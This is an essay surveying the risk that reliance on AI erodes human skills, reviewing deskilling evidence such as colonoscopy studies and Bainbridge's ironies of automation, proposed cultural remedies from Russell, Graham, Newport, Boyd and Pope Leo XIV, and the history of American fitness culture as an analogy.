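# Cultural remedies for human enfeeblement by AI

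## What enfeeblement is, and how skills are lost to machines

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "human enfeeblement" to mean the loss of competence and self-direction that follows when people rely on machines to do what they used to do themselves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on how AI could threaten human survival, lists it as a separate type of risk, in which people grow physically or mentally weaker because AI systems help them or interfere with them. People with weaker judgement might also mismanage the hazardous technologies they inherit from earlier generations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has likened the end point to being a passenger on a cruise ship run by machines. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) endorses his view that the problem needs a cultural answer as well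 as a technical one. A cultural answer would use ideals, habits, schooling and prestige to favour people who can do things unaided. How much it could achieve depends on what people lose to machines and whether they can get it back.

Enfeeblement can happen without anyone choosing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as the sum of countless small decisions to delegate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that firms and armies also face outside pressure, because once AI-managed operations set the pace, they need still more AI to keep up, until people lack the skills to take command again. Both arguments are about where a trend might lead, and neither rests on measurements of lost skill.

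### Offloading, deskilling and atrophy

Discussions of enfeeblement often conflate three changes that differ in how hard they are to undo. Cognitive offloading is choosing to let a tool carry out a mental operation. Someone who stores phone numbers instead of memorising them can go back to memorising them tomorrow. Deskilling is the weakening of a skill through disuse, which renewed practice usually reverses. Atrophy would be a lasting loss of an underlying capacity, such as the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes these distinctions. It argues that atrophy is a serious risk but concedes that most of its evidence concerns offloading and short-term deskilling.

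That evidence is reasonably good. In well-known experiments on internet search, which the preprint cites, people who expected a computer to save information remembered it less well but were better at remembering where to find it. The evidence for deskilling includes a long record from industrial automation and a more recent field experiment in Turkish high schools, where access to GPT-4 raised pupils' performance until the researchers took it away.

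The evidence for atrophy is much weaker, and atrophy remains a hypothesis. The closest to direct evidence is a study by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, which recorded the brain activity of 54 adults writing essays. Those who had written with ChatGPT and then wrote without it showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than people who had worked unaided from the start. Only 18 people took part in that final comparison, and a published commentary argues that the study is too small for several of its claims. Weak connectivity while writing an essay also doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. The preprint also cites animal research in which new neurons survived only if the animal went on to learn something effortful. It predicts from this that people who hand over mental effort will lose some of the neural basis for it, but states that no one has direct evidence of such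 an effect from AI.

The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) who considered themselves dependent on chatbots felt that their abilities were wasting away, and some felt like impostors. These reports don't settle whether they had lost skills, because a person who has asked a chatbot first for a year can't easily tell whether they have lost the skill or only their confidence in it.

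These differences affect which remedies can work. A change of habit is enough to reverse offloading, but reversing deskilling takes practice, and people have to find time for it. If atrophy is real, cultural change might come too late for people it has already affected.

### Bainbridge's irony

In the usual account, skill loss begins when a machine takes over a task because it can do the work better or more cheaply. The person stops practising and the skill fades, but the output is as good as ever, so there is no sign of the loss. By then the person's remaining job is to check the machine, which draws on the skill that has faded.

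The last step comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) about the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers had automated the running of the plant and left the operator to monitor it and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that both jobs were now harder. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing above and below its target. This timing deteriorates quickly without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when a malfunction requires more than ordinary skill.

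Knowledge fades too, because people recall things less readily when they use them less often. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and the systems relied on that experience. Bainbridge also worried that later operators would never have it, and she doubted that classroom teaching could replace it.

Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the job, the human has no sound basis for deciding when the computer is wrong. She called monitoring it "an impossible task". She advised giving operators a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training,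 since their operators would get the least practice.

She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Skill gave those workers status and the knowledge that they could cope if they had to, and they wanted to keep practising without anyone urging them.

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and experience of control rooms, so extending her argument to AI requires separate evidence. There is some evidence that people check AI badly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that wrong advice misled even physicians with training in AI literacy. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* describes two large studies in which adults who solved logic problems with ChatGPT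 did better than they would have alone, but overestimated their scores by about four points. These findings concern people while they are using AI, and don't show that they were once better at checking and lost the skill through disuse, which is the part of Bainbridge's argument that matters most for enfeeblement.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known clinical evidence on deskilling comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who regularly used AI to find growths in the bowel became worse at finding them without it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

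Four centres introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived and the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations in the later period. The 19 endoscopists who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

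Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after exposure to AI. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

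The trial assigned AI and non-AI days at random, but the comparison that matters here is between two periods that were not randomly assigned. Much else changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to test this, but the researchers had none. They also acknowledge that the large falls at the two centres with the highest starting rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to move back towards the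 average.

Two further details make it less likely that the doctors simply lost skill. First, the detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier, though after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Trials elsewhere have found that such systems raise detection by about 8 points, so something may have lowered detection in the second period both with and without AI. Second, the doctors kept practicing unaided, since nearly half of the examinations in the second period took place without AI. If the fall is real, reduced attention explains it better than disuse does. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Osmani likewise doubted that such experienced clinicians could lose a skill in three months, and wondered if they had only changed their habits.

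A later Norwegian trial supports that doubt. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

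| Study and group | Without AI, before exposure | With AI | Without AI, after first exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. The inexperienced doctors may still have been learning during the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling, and a small number of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are more informative, though they don't rule out a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were using AI on other days throughout the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, and suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Together, the two studies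 make it plausible that doctors perform worse unaided while AI is part of their routine, but they don't support the idea that the damage is permanent.

### Is unaided skill the right thing to measure?

People have long handed mental work to tools. Writing took over much of the work of memory and calculators took over arithmetic, yet measured intelligence rose through most of the twentieth century. The philosophical form of this objection comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998). *The Extended Mind* argues that the mind need not end at the skull. In the philosopher Brie Gertler's summary, a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of her cognitive processing. The paper's most famous example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what other people would memorise. Clark and Chalmers hold that some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook. On this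 view, testing an endoscopist with the AI switched off is like testing Otto without his notebook. The test leaves out how well the doctor and the tool work together, which is what patients depend on.

The usual reply is that tools can be unavailable or wrong. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, commenting for the Science Media Centre, gave the example of a hospital that loses its AI to a cyber-attack. Error is the harder problem, because catching a confidently stated mistake takes the judgement the person has stopped exercising. Otto also has more to check in a chatbot's answer than in his notebook, which contains only what he put there.

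This reply is good, but it covers fewer cases than people who fear enfeeblement would like. It gives almost no reason to keep up long division, because calculators rarely fail and a spare is cheap. It is strongest where failures are rare, serious and hard to spot. Mastery, a high level of unaided skill that people value partly for its own sake, needs a different defence.

### Appeals, norms and structures

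Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to stay good at unaided colonoscopy. The head of department could urge them to keep in practice. This is a hortatory appeal, a call to behave differently that doesn't change any rules, incentives or surrounding conditions. The hospital could instead set AI-free days, test unaided performance or pay for simulator time. These are structural measures, which make the desired behaviour required, easier or better rewarded. A social norm lies between the two. It is a shared expectation about behaviour that people uphold by approval and disapproval. If colleagues thought less of a doctor who couldn't work without the AI, that norm could influence doctors' behaviour without any rule. An appeal sometimes helps to create a norm, and a norm can make a rule easier to introduce.

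Appeals are weakest in a collective action problem, where everyone ends up worse off if each person makes the choice that is best for them. A firm that sets aside hours for unaided practice bears the cost itself, while its rivals deliver sooner and can hire the people it has trained. Every firm might prefer that someone in the profession can still do the work by hand, but each does best by leaving the training to others. Urging one firm to provide it therefore amounts to asking that firm to lose business. Appeals may work better on someone who would gain from practice whatever other people did and merely finds it tedious. That person may need only encouragement or a companion.

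*The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* concludes from the history of physical exercise that no amount of exhortation restores a behaviour once the environment works against it. That is a strong claim to rest on one history. People have tried many times to hold on to a demanding skill after something easier came along, and five questions help in comparing what happened:

- What did they keep? A working skill can shrink to a hobby or a ceremony and still go by the same name.
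- How many people kept it? A few devoted experts may be enough to preserve a craft, but they can't stand in for a population able to run its own affairs.
- Who paid, in money, time or forgone convenience?
- What enforced it: a law, an examination, an employer, the opinion of neighbours, or nothing beyond enjoyment?
- Did it hold when it became expensive? Plenty of people will praise a skill that costs them nothing to keep, so the informative moment is the one at which the easier way became cheap and good, and rivals had begun to use it.

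## Calls for a culture that values unaided skill

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2019) is mainly about how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. In about two pages at the end, Stuart Russell calls for a cultural remedy to a danger that would remain even if people kept that power.

More than 100 billion people have lived on Earth, and Russell estimates that they spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, roughly ten years each, to keep civilisation going. Books alone weren't enough, because people had to learn what was in them before they could use it. Every generation therefore had a practical reason to teach the next. Machines that can both store knowledge and act on it remove that reason, and Russell thinks the change will then be very hard to reverse.

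Russell considers the objection that a well-designed machine would understand how much people value competence and would refuse to take over. He accepts that it might refuse, but says "myopic, lazy humans" may not accept the refusal. He calls the result a tragedy of the commons. For any one person, years of hard study to learn what a machine already knows may seem pointless, but if everyone thinks that way, humanity loses its autonomy. The solution, he writes, "seems to be cultural, not technical". He wants a movement that turns people's ideals and preferences towards "autonomy, agency, and ability" and away from self-indulgence and dependency.

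This explains well why good engineering might not be enough. It is less clear how many people would have to keep learning, because Russell doesn't say whether he wants humanity only to be able to cope in an emergency or each person to direct their own life. Recruiting and training some experts might be enough for the first aim, but the second requires nearly everyone to change.

Russell acknowledges that the change he wants would require "human preference engineering on a global scale" and radical changes in how society works. This is in tension with the rest of the book, where he blames social media algorithms for changing users' preferences to make them more predictable, and expects future rules to prohibit designs that consistently manipulate what people want. A movement with a public purpose is different from an algorithm designed to get clicks, but whether that purpose makes the engineering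 legitimate is a question for political philosophy. Russell also suggests that superintelligent machines might have to help shape the solution and find the right balance for each person. He compares this to a parent who could tie a child's shoelaces but chooses not to, though he doubts that humanity will remain in the child's position.

Earlier in the same chapter, Russell proposes much more specific remedies for other dangers: tests that software must pass before sale, professional codes of conduct, and an expansion of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. But he names no one except "we" to address enfeeblement. He introduces the subject with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people depend on a machine that they no longer understand. Its hero, Kuno, says that his only remedy is to tell people again and again that he has seen the hills of Wessex. Kuno can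 only urge people to change, and Russell describes him as powerless.

### What is left of the Spartan comparison

In a passing comparison, Russell describes the movement he wants as a modern, cultural version of Sparta's military ethos. Sparta is his only historical model for the change, and the ancient evidence does not suggest that ideals alone kept the Spartans in training.

Spartan training was compulsory, and a citizen's son had to go through it to become a citizen. The Spartans had time for it because they forced a subject people, the helots, to farm their land. Herodotus writes in the *Histories* that seven helots accompanied each of the 5,000 Spartans who fought the Persians at Plataea in 479 BC. Machines could provide the same free time without the injustice, so this part of the comparison carries over rather well.

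Spartans needed to be good soldiers, partly because of the helots, whom Aristotle compares in the *Politics* to an enemy lying in wait for their masters' misfortunes. In the future that Russell fears, people no longer have a practical need for skill. Aristotle thought that Sparta failed in a similar situation: its citizens were secure while they were at war but declined after they had won supremacy, because nobody had taught them how to use leisure.

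A demanding ideal can keep its prestige while fewer and fewer people practise it. In Sparta, the number of people who lived up to the ideal collapsed. Herodotus gives a figure of about 8,000 Spartan men in 480 BC. Aristotle, writing about 150 years later, says there were fewer than 1,000, in a country that could have supported 30,000 heavy infantry. He blamed the concentration of land in a few hands. A man who could no longer pay his share of the common meals lost his citizenship.

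A small group whose members watch one another can reserve honour for those who master a hard skill, and people will then put up with a great deal to learn it. The Spartans combined honour with compulsion, exclusion and a dangerous enemy, so their history can't show how well honour works by itself.

### Writers and everyone else

Paul Graham, an essayist and co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, makes a similar argument about writing. Graham (2024) predicts in *Writes and Write-Nots* that in a couple of decades few people will be able to write.

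Writing well is hard, Graham argues, because it requires clear thinking, yet many jobs demand it, and more prestigious jobs tend to demand more of it. Until recently, the only ways to avoid learning were to pay someone else or to plagiarise. He notes that the passages plagiarised by professors are usually dull, and infers that the professors couldn't write even routine prose themselves. Everyone else who had to write had to learn how. AI has removed almost all of that pressure, at school and at work. People who enjoy writing will carry on, but those who would have become adequate only because they had to will never learn. That will leave good writers and people who can't write at all, with no one in between.

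Graham accepts that technology often makes skills obsolete without harm, as it did with blacksmithing, but he thinks writing is different because one kind of thinking can only be done by writing. He therefore expects a world of "writes and write-nots" to also be one of "thinks and think-nots". He compares this to physical strength. Most jobs before industrialisation made people strong, but now people are strong only if they choose to exercise. He expects that people will likewise be intelligent only if they choose to work at it.

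The last step goes further than the argument allows. If writing makes one kind of thinking possible, people who never write will lose that kind, but they may still reason well in conversation, in a workshop or with a spreadsheet. Every's *Writing as a Way of Thinking* (2024), a reply in an online newsletter, objects to the same step. It agrees that writing is a way of thinking, but rejects equating the two and expects AI to augment people instead of replacing them. It offers managers as the best clue to what will happen, because their work still involves deep thinking. The example is useful, but most of today's managers went through schools and junior jobs that made them write. They resemble the first operators of Bainbridge's automated plants, who had once run the process by hand. Managers who have had a chatbot since childhood will be a harder test of the reply's view.

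Graham offers no data for his forecast and proposes no measures. He appeals only to the reader's self-respect, saying that he knows which half he wants to be in and bets that the reader does too. Unlike Russell's learner, who must make a personal effort for a benefit that all of humanity shares, Graham's writer gets to think more clearly whatever anyone else does, so a remedy may only need to persuade people that the effort is worth it. But a student with an essay due tomorrow has to make the effort now, and the benefit may take years to show.

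### Newport's revolution in defence of thinking

Cal Newport, a professor who writes about technology and work, has a more practical programme. In March 2026 he published a long essay in the *New York Times*, "There's a Good Reason You Can't Concentrate", which he summarises in a blog post, *In Defense of Thinking* (Newport, 2026). Ten years earlier, in his book *Deep Work*, he worried that people couldn't find enough time to concentrate. He now thinks they are losing the ability to think deeply, however much time they have. He blames workplace messaging and video meetings, social media built to be addictive, and AI tools that offer short cuts through the demanding work that remains.

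His main suggestions belong to three groups:

- **Personal habits.** Adults should stop using social media and leave their phones charging in one place at home instead of carrying them around.
- **Workplace rules.** Employers should keep phones and laptops out of meetings and find ways of working together that don't need constant messages. They should also stop telling staff vaguely to "use AI" and adopt it only where it makes people smarter.
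- **Law.** Citizens should press Congress to follow Australia and ban social media for children.

Only the advice to employers about AI deals directly with enfeeblement. The other measures address distraction rather than the delegation of tasks to AI. Leaving a phone in the kitchen may help someone concentrate on a report, but it doesn't stop them from asking a chatbot to write it.

In *Thinking is a muscle* (Daher, 2026), a short article for the news site Axios, Newport also offers a historical model. He compares digital media to junk food and recalls President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. The cardiologist Paul Dudley White used public interest in the case to explain heart disease and tell Americans they could lower their risk through diet and exercise. Daher stresses that Newport hopes for a collective change, because institutions, policy and culture all helped to make diet and exercise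 social norms, though how far they succeeded is a separate question. This account of how change happens is more demanding than Graham's because it doesn't leave the outcome to individual choice.

However, such a programme is hard to keep collective. *How to Save Your Brain with Cal Newport*, a podcast about the essay, promises "an effective workout program for the brains of adults and children". In *How Do I Build “Cognitive Fitness”?*, on his own podcast, Newport offers a five-part personal routine. Personal advice spreads most easily because a listener can start a routine right away, whereas a ban needs Congress and a rule about meetings needs a manager.

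Newport's own career gives some idea of what such advice can achieve. *Deep Work* has sold more than two million copies in over 45 languages, about as much success as an author could expect from a book of this kind. Yet Newport reports that the problems it described "have been getting steadily worse". They might have got worse still without the book, and many of its readers may have benefited, but two million buyers are a small minority of the people who work at a screen.

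### A council that starts with unease

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, announced a Council on AI Ethics in February 2026. It is modeled on the President's Council on Bioethics, which the physician and ethicist Leon Kass first led. The new council's nineteen members include philosophers, theologians, lawyers and an air force officer. One member, Brian Boyd, wrote the founding document with contributions from two others. He is also the US faith liaison at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

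Boyd, in *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), begins with Aristotle's idea that people become what they repeatedly do. Each time someone has a task to finish, the benefit of using AI seems much greater than the harm, because the person is busy and the tool works. The harm appears only later, in the habits that have formed. This resembles Russell's commons argument, except that the conflict involves only one person's choices, and the same person who saves time this week has lost something ten years later.

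Boyd also gives a reason to want skill apart from its usefulness. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who expects people without AI glasses to be at a "cognitive disadvantage" compared with their colleagues and competitors. Boyd contrasts this with an 1894 speech by the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who held that denying people education denies them "the means of freedom". Zuckerberg treats knowledge as an advantage over other people, which a better machine can always increase. For Douglass, education changes the person who receives it, so nobody can have it done on their behalf. If Douglass is right, people have a reason to learn even when machines are cheap, reliable and always available. Arguments that depend on machines breaking down or making errors don't cover that case.

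Boyd cites Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame, who has written that AI gives her independence. An app describes her surroundings, and ChatGPT converts mathematical problems into a form her screen reader can handle. Russell's movement would promote autonomy and oppose dependency, but Simon has gained autonomy by depending on a machine. Boyd welcomes this but worries that a society that prizes self-reliance may stop valuing people who help one another. He describes human beings as "rational and dependent animals", so he would be unlikely to join a movement against dependency itself.

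His best example of an ideal that changed behaviour comes from the University of Tulsa, where the philosopher Jennifer Frey found that students in her Honors College almost never used AI to cheat. She explained that they were "deeply invested" in an education that they saw as a matter of their own humanity. The students had chosen a demanding programme, so they may not have been typical, and the evidence is a teacher's own account. Even so, it suggests that a small community can make honest effort normal. The university later closed the programme when its administrators changed their priorities, even though the students were still committed to it.

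Boyd states that the council does not presuppose how society should respond to AI. It plans to study particular uses and invites others to join the inquiry. Its members treat ordinary people's unease as a starting point for ethics, following Kass, who wrote of "the wisdom of repugnance" in his case against human cloning. Unease can make people stop and think, but it is a poor guide to which skills they should keep. Many people would feel uneasy about a sermon written by AI and very few about a calculator, but how uneasy people feel doesn't show what they have lost.

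### The Pope and the homily

In one of Boyd's imagined scenes, a churchgoer asks a pastor why the sermon fell flat and learns that an AI wrote it during a busy week. Pope Leo XIV had already discussed the use of AI for homilies, the talks priests give during Mass, with the priests of Rome on 19 February 2026. In *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Leo XIV (2026) invited them "to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence".

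One reason he gave was that intelligence needs exercise, just as muscles die if people don't use them. The more important reason, he said, was that a true homily shares the priest's faith, which AI will never be able to do, and that parishioners want to see their priest's own experience of Christ.

Graham and Newport also compare the mind to the body, which implies a factual claim that research on lasting loss doesn't yet support. If the comparison is accurate, it is less alarming than it sounds, because most people can rebuild a weak muscle. The second reason, the argument about faith, depends much less on evidence. It would hold even if AI wrote better homilies and priests lost no ability. It applies wherever the value of something lies in who made it, as with a eulogy or a love letter, but not to tasks like doing one's own accounts.

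Of all these advocates, Leo XIV had the most power over his audience. As bishop of Rome, he could have tried to make his advice a rule for his clergy, but he invited them to follow it instead. A rule would have been hard to enforce because a bishop can't easily tell who wrote a homily, and it makes little sense to order someone to share their faith sincerely. The priests' incentives have not changed, and a tired priest can still use a chatbot to write his homily on a Saturday night.

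Pope Leo XIV's wider diagnosis is close to Russell's. In his message for the Church's World Day of Communications, he wrote that the challenge "is not technological, but anthropological" (United States bishops' conference, *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*, 2026). In May he followed this with *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

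### Who would have to act

These advocates agree that something valuable is at risk, but they propose different changes, and some don't say who should make them.

| Proposal | What it would change | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Russell: a movement for autonomy and ability | Ideals and preferences | "We", perhaps with help from machines |
| Graham: choose to be someone who writes | Habits | Each reader, by implication |
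| Newport: give up social media, put the phone away | Habits | Individual adults |
| Newport: fewer devices and messages, selective use of AI | Workplace rules | Employers |
| Newport: a social media ban for children | Law | Congress |
| Boyd: a shared inquiry into human flourishing | Ideals | Nobody yet |
| Leo XIV: write homilies without AI | Habits | The priests of Rome |

Most of the proposals simply urge people to change. Graham's writer and Leo XIV's priest would at least benefit from their own effort, whereas Russell describes a collective action problem and then proposes that people adopt new ideals. That could work if the ideals became a social norm, but he doesn't explain how the norm would start.

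The table includes almost nothing on prestige or schooling. Graham hints that writers will be the enviable half, and Boyd asks whether people admire competitors who navigate a forest with only a map and compass, but neither suggests how to raise the standing of unaided work. Boyd writes at length about education but recommends no change to any curriculum or examination. Newport is the only one of the five to ask for a new law to protect thinking, and that law would keep children off social media but not stop them from using chatbots to do their homework.

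## Physical fitness culture after machines replaced labour

Graham and Newport both compare thinking to physical exercise, and Newport takes the American fitness movement as his model. That movement grew up after machines took over most heavy work. About 90% of American workers farmed in 1790, and fewer than 2% did in 2000. Jobs kept getting lighter even after most people had left farming. According to *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis*, American men used about 142 fewer kilocalories a day at work in 2008 than in the early 1960s, roughly what half an hour of brisk walking burns. Women used about 124 fewer. Over the same decades, Americans came to agree that they should exercise, but the number who did so regularly was far smaller.

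### From sideshow to civic duty

Around 1900, most Americans thought it odd to train the body on purpose. *Fit Nation*, by the historian Natalia Mehlman Petrzela, describes strongmen such as Eugen Sandow, who showed off their muscles to paying crowds. Most strongmen worked at carnivals and circuses, and people came to stare at them rather than to copy them. Sandow insisted that the strength he had deliberately trained was very different from that of a mere "breaker of stones". In 1905 the police tried to turn crowds away from a physical culture exhibition at Madison Square Garden because an anti-obscenity campaigner considered it indecent.

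Petrzela explains this suspicion in a radio interview, KJZZ's *How fitness in America went from a circus act*. A man who lifted weights outside organised sport seemed vain and perhaps effeminate. People thought hard exercise made women masculine and could damage their fertility. Physical effort was for labourers, and a fat body signalled wealth. Attitudes began to change as more middle- and upper-class people took sedentary jobs, especially in the 1920s and 1950s, and had to set aside time to exercise.

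During the Cold War, exercise became a matter of national defence. The doctor Hans Kraus and his colleague Ruth Hirschland, better known as the fitness campaigner Bonnie Prudden, compared American and European children on six physical tests. TIME magazine recounts that 57.9% of the Americans failed at least one, against about 8% of the Europeans. The tests set a minimum and did not measure athletic ability. Topend Sports' *Kraus-Weber (K-W) Test* lists five exercises for the muscles of the trunk and hips and one in which the child bends to touch the floor. A child who failed any of the six failed overall, so a strong child who was too stiff to touch the floor failed. A single comparison also couldn't show whether American children had become weaker over time.

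President Eisenhower was alarmed enough to create the President's Council on Youth Fitness in July 1956. According to the JFK Library, the council never settled what "fitness" meant, and some people connected with it felt a state-ordered programme for the young would be almost communist or fascist. Eisenhower rarely spoke about the subject and attended none of the council's annual conferences.

John F. Kennedy took far more interest. In "The Soft American", an article he published just before taking office, he called the country's growing softness a menace to society. He put a successful football coach in charge of the council. He also revived an old challenge for marine officers to march fifty miles in twenty hours, and many civilians tried it. His brother Robert walked the full distance through snow and slush in leather oxfords.

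Even so, the council had no power to impose a national programme. *Selling American Vigor*, an extract on the American history website Bunk, traces this to two conflicting ideals. Leaders wanted American men to be strong but also independent, and proposals for universal military training had proved unacceptable. So the council turned to advertising, and in 1963 it reported using $15 million worth at no cost to taxpayers. Seventeen major cartoonists featured fitness in their work, and children did sit-ups to a specially written song called "Chicken Fat". A President's Council fact sheet records that the council's exercise book for adults sold 385,000 copies in a year.

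It is hard to tell how much fitter this made anyone. The JFK Library describes pilot projects in six states with almost a quarter of a million schoolchildren. After a year, the number who passed a fitness test had risen by half, and the library credits the programme with a measurable improvement nationwide. But children usually do better on a test they have trained for, and a gain over one school year is weak evidence of how active they were as adults.

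Petrzela credits the government's campaign with making exercise look less like vanity by treating it as a civic activity. By the 1980s, a private industry was selling exercise as part of a good life. Other changes also helped. Americans were richer, the Vic Tanny chain had popularised annual gym memberships, and jogging had caught on with both men and women. Judi Sheppard Missett, who founded the dance-exercise company Jazzercise, credited part of her success to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Women no longer needed a man to sign their credit-card applications, so they could sign up for classes more easily. Because these changes accompanied the campaign, we can't tell from this history what its message would have achieved alone.

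### The return of the school fitness test

Schools are where the government came closest to making fitness compulsory. In 1966 President Johnson created an award for children who scored above the 85th percentile on every item of a national fitness test, so by design most children could never win it. History News Network's *Why Doesn't the Fitness Industry Respond to Americans' Real Needs for Exercise?*, an extract from an article in *The Atlantic* that draws on Petrzela, argues that the test put many people off exercise for life. Children as young as six ran and did pull-ups in front of their classmates, and schools didn't have to teach them anything between tests that would help them improve. This is a plausible explanation for adults' reluctance to exercise, but the extract offers no measurements to support it. In 2012 the Obama administration replaced the test with a programme that emphasised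 health and individual progress.

On 31 July 2025, President Trump ordered the return of the Presidential Fitness Test. Virginia's governor issued his own order to bring it back that November, according to Potomac Local News' *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order to Reestablish the Presidential Fitness Test* (2025). In May 2026 Trump also revived the Presidential Physical Fitness Award, describing the aim as passing on "our values of excellence and competitiveness", according to Associated Press' *The Presidential Physical Fitness Award is back* (2026).

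The new version is less exclusive than that language suggests. Military Times' *Presidential Fitness Test to be required at Defense Department schools* (2026) reports that children choose one of two exercises in each of three categories and must meet a standard for their age and sex. A ten-year-old boy, for example, has to do 45 curl-ups and 22 push-ups and run a mile in 7 minutes 57 seconds. He doesn't have to beat 85% of other boys, so a whole class could succeed.

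The federal requirement covers only the Defense Department's 161 schools, though the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, hopes they will be a pilot for the rest of the country. Some other schools have also brought back the Presidential Fitness Test. In August, FOX 13 News Utah's *Presidential fitness test returns to some schools* (2026) named an elementary school in Okeechobee, Florida, among the first. In ABC News's *Will the return of the Presidential Fitness Test improve kids' physical activity* (2026), specialists in human movement welcomed the attention to fitness but doubted that a test alone would make children more active.

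### How active people are now

Strain, Flaxman and colleagues (2024) provide the best global figures in *National, regional, and global trends in insufficient physical activity among adults*. They pooled 507 surveys with 5.7 million participants and estimated the share of adults who fell short of 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, 75 minutes of vigorous activity, or an equivalent mix. That share rose from 23.4% in 2000 to 31.3% in 2022, or about 1.8 billion people.

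| Adults who are insufficiently active | 2000 | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 23.4% | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| High-income western countries | 31.6% | 30.1% | 27.7% |
| High-income Asia Pacific | 28.9% | 36.5% | 48.1% |
| South Asia | 22.4% | 32.1% | 45.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 21.7% | 19.2% | 16.8% |

Inactivity rose globally but fell in high-income western countries, where fitness culture is strongest, so the global rise doesn't show that fitness culture failed there. Strain and colleagues put the probability that this decline is real at 90% and suggest that policies to promote activity may have helped. However, the surveys rely on self-reports and combine activity at work, at home, while travelling and in leisure time, so the decline could mean that more people jog or that fewer have given up manual jobs.

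American figures look much worse. TIME quotes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as saying that only one in four adults meets the guidelines, and Petrzela puts the share at a little over 20%. Definitions may account for much of the gap with other figures, since Strain and colleagues point out that some national estimates count only leisure-time activity. Leisure-time activity is closer to what a fitness culture is supposed to change, and by that measure most Americans have not taken up regular exercise, though nearly all of them approve of it.

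Physical measurements are also discouraging. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* cites evidence that young men's grip strength fell by about 20% between 1985 and 2016, while gyms were spreading. Its opening summary applies this figure to adults in wealthy countries generally, but its more detailed account mentions only young men. Children's aerobic fitness declined across a group of mostly developed countries through the 1980s and 1990s, then levelled off in many of the richer ones.

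Elite athletes kept improving. In 1954, the year Kraus and Hirschland published their findings, Roger Bannister became the first man to run a mile in under four minutes. In 1999 Hicham El Guerrouj lowered the record to 3 minutes 43 seconds. Better coaching, better tracks and more competitors can push records down even while the average child gets slower, so records are a poor measure of whether the fitness movement succeeded.

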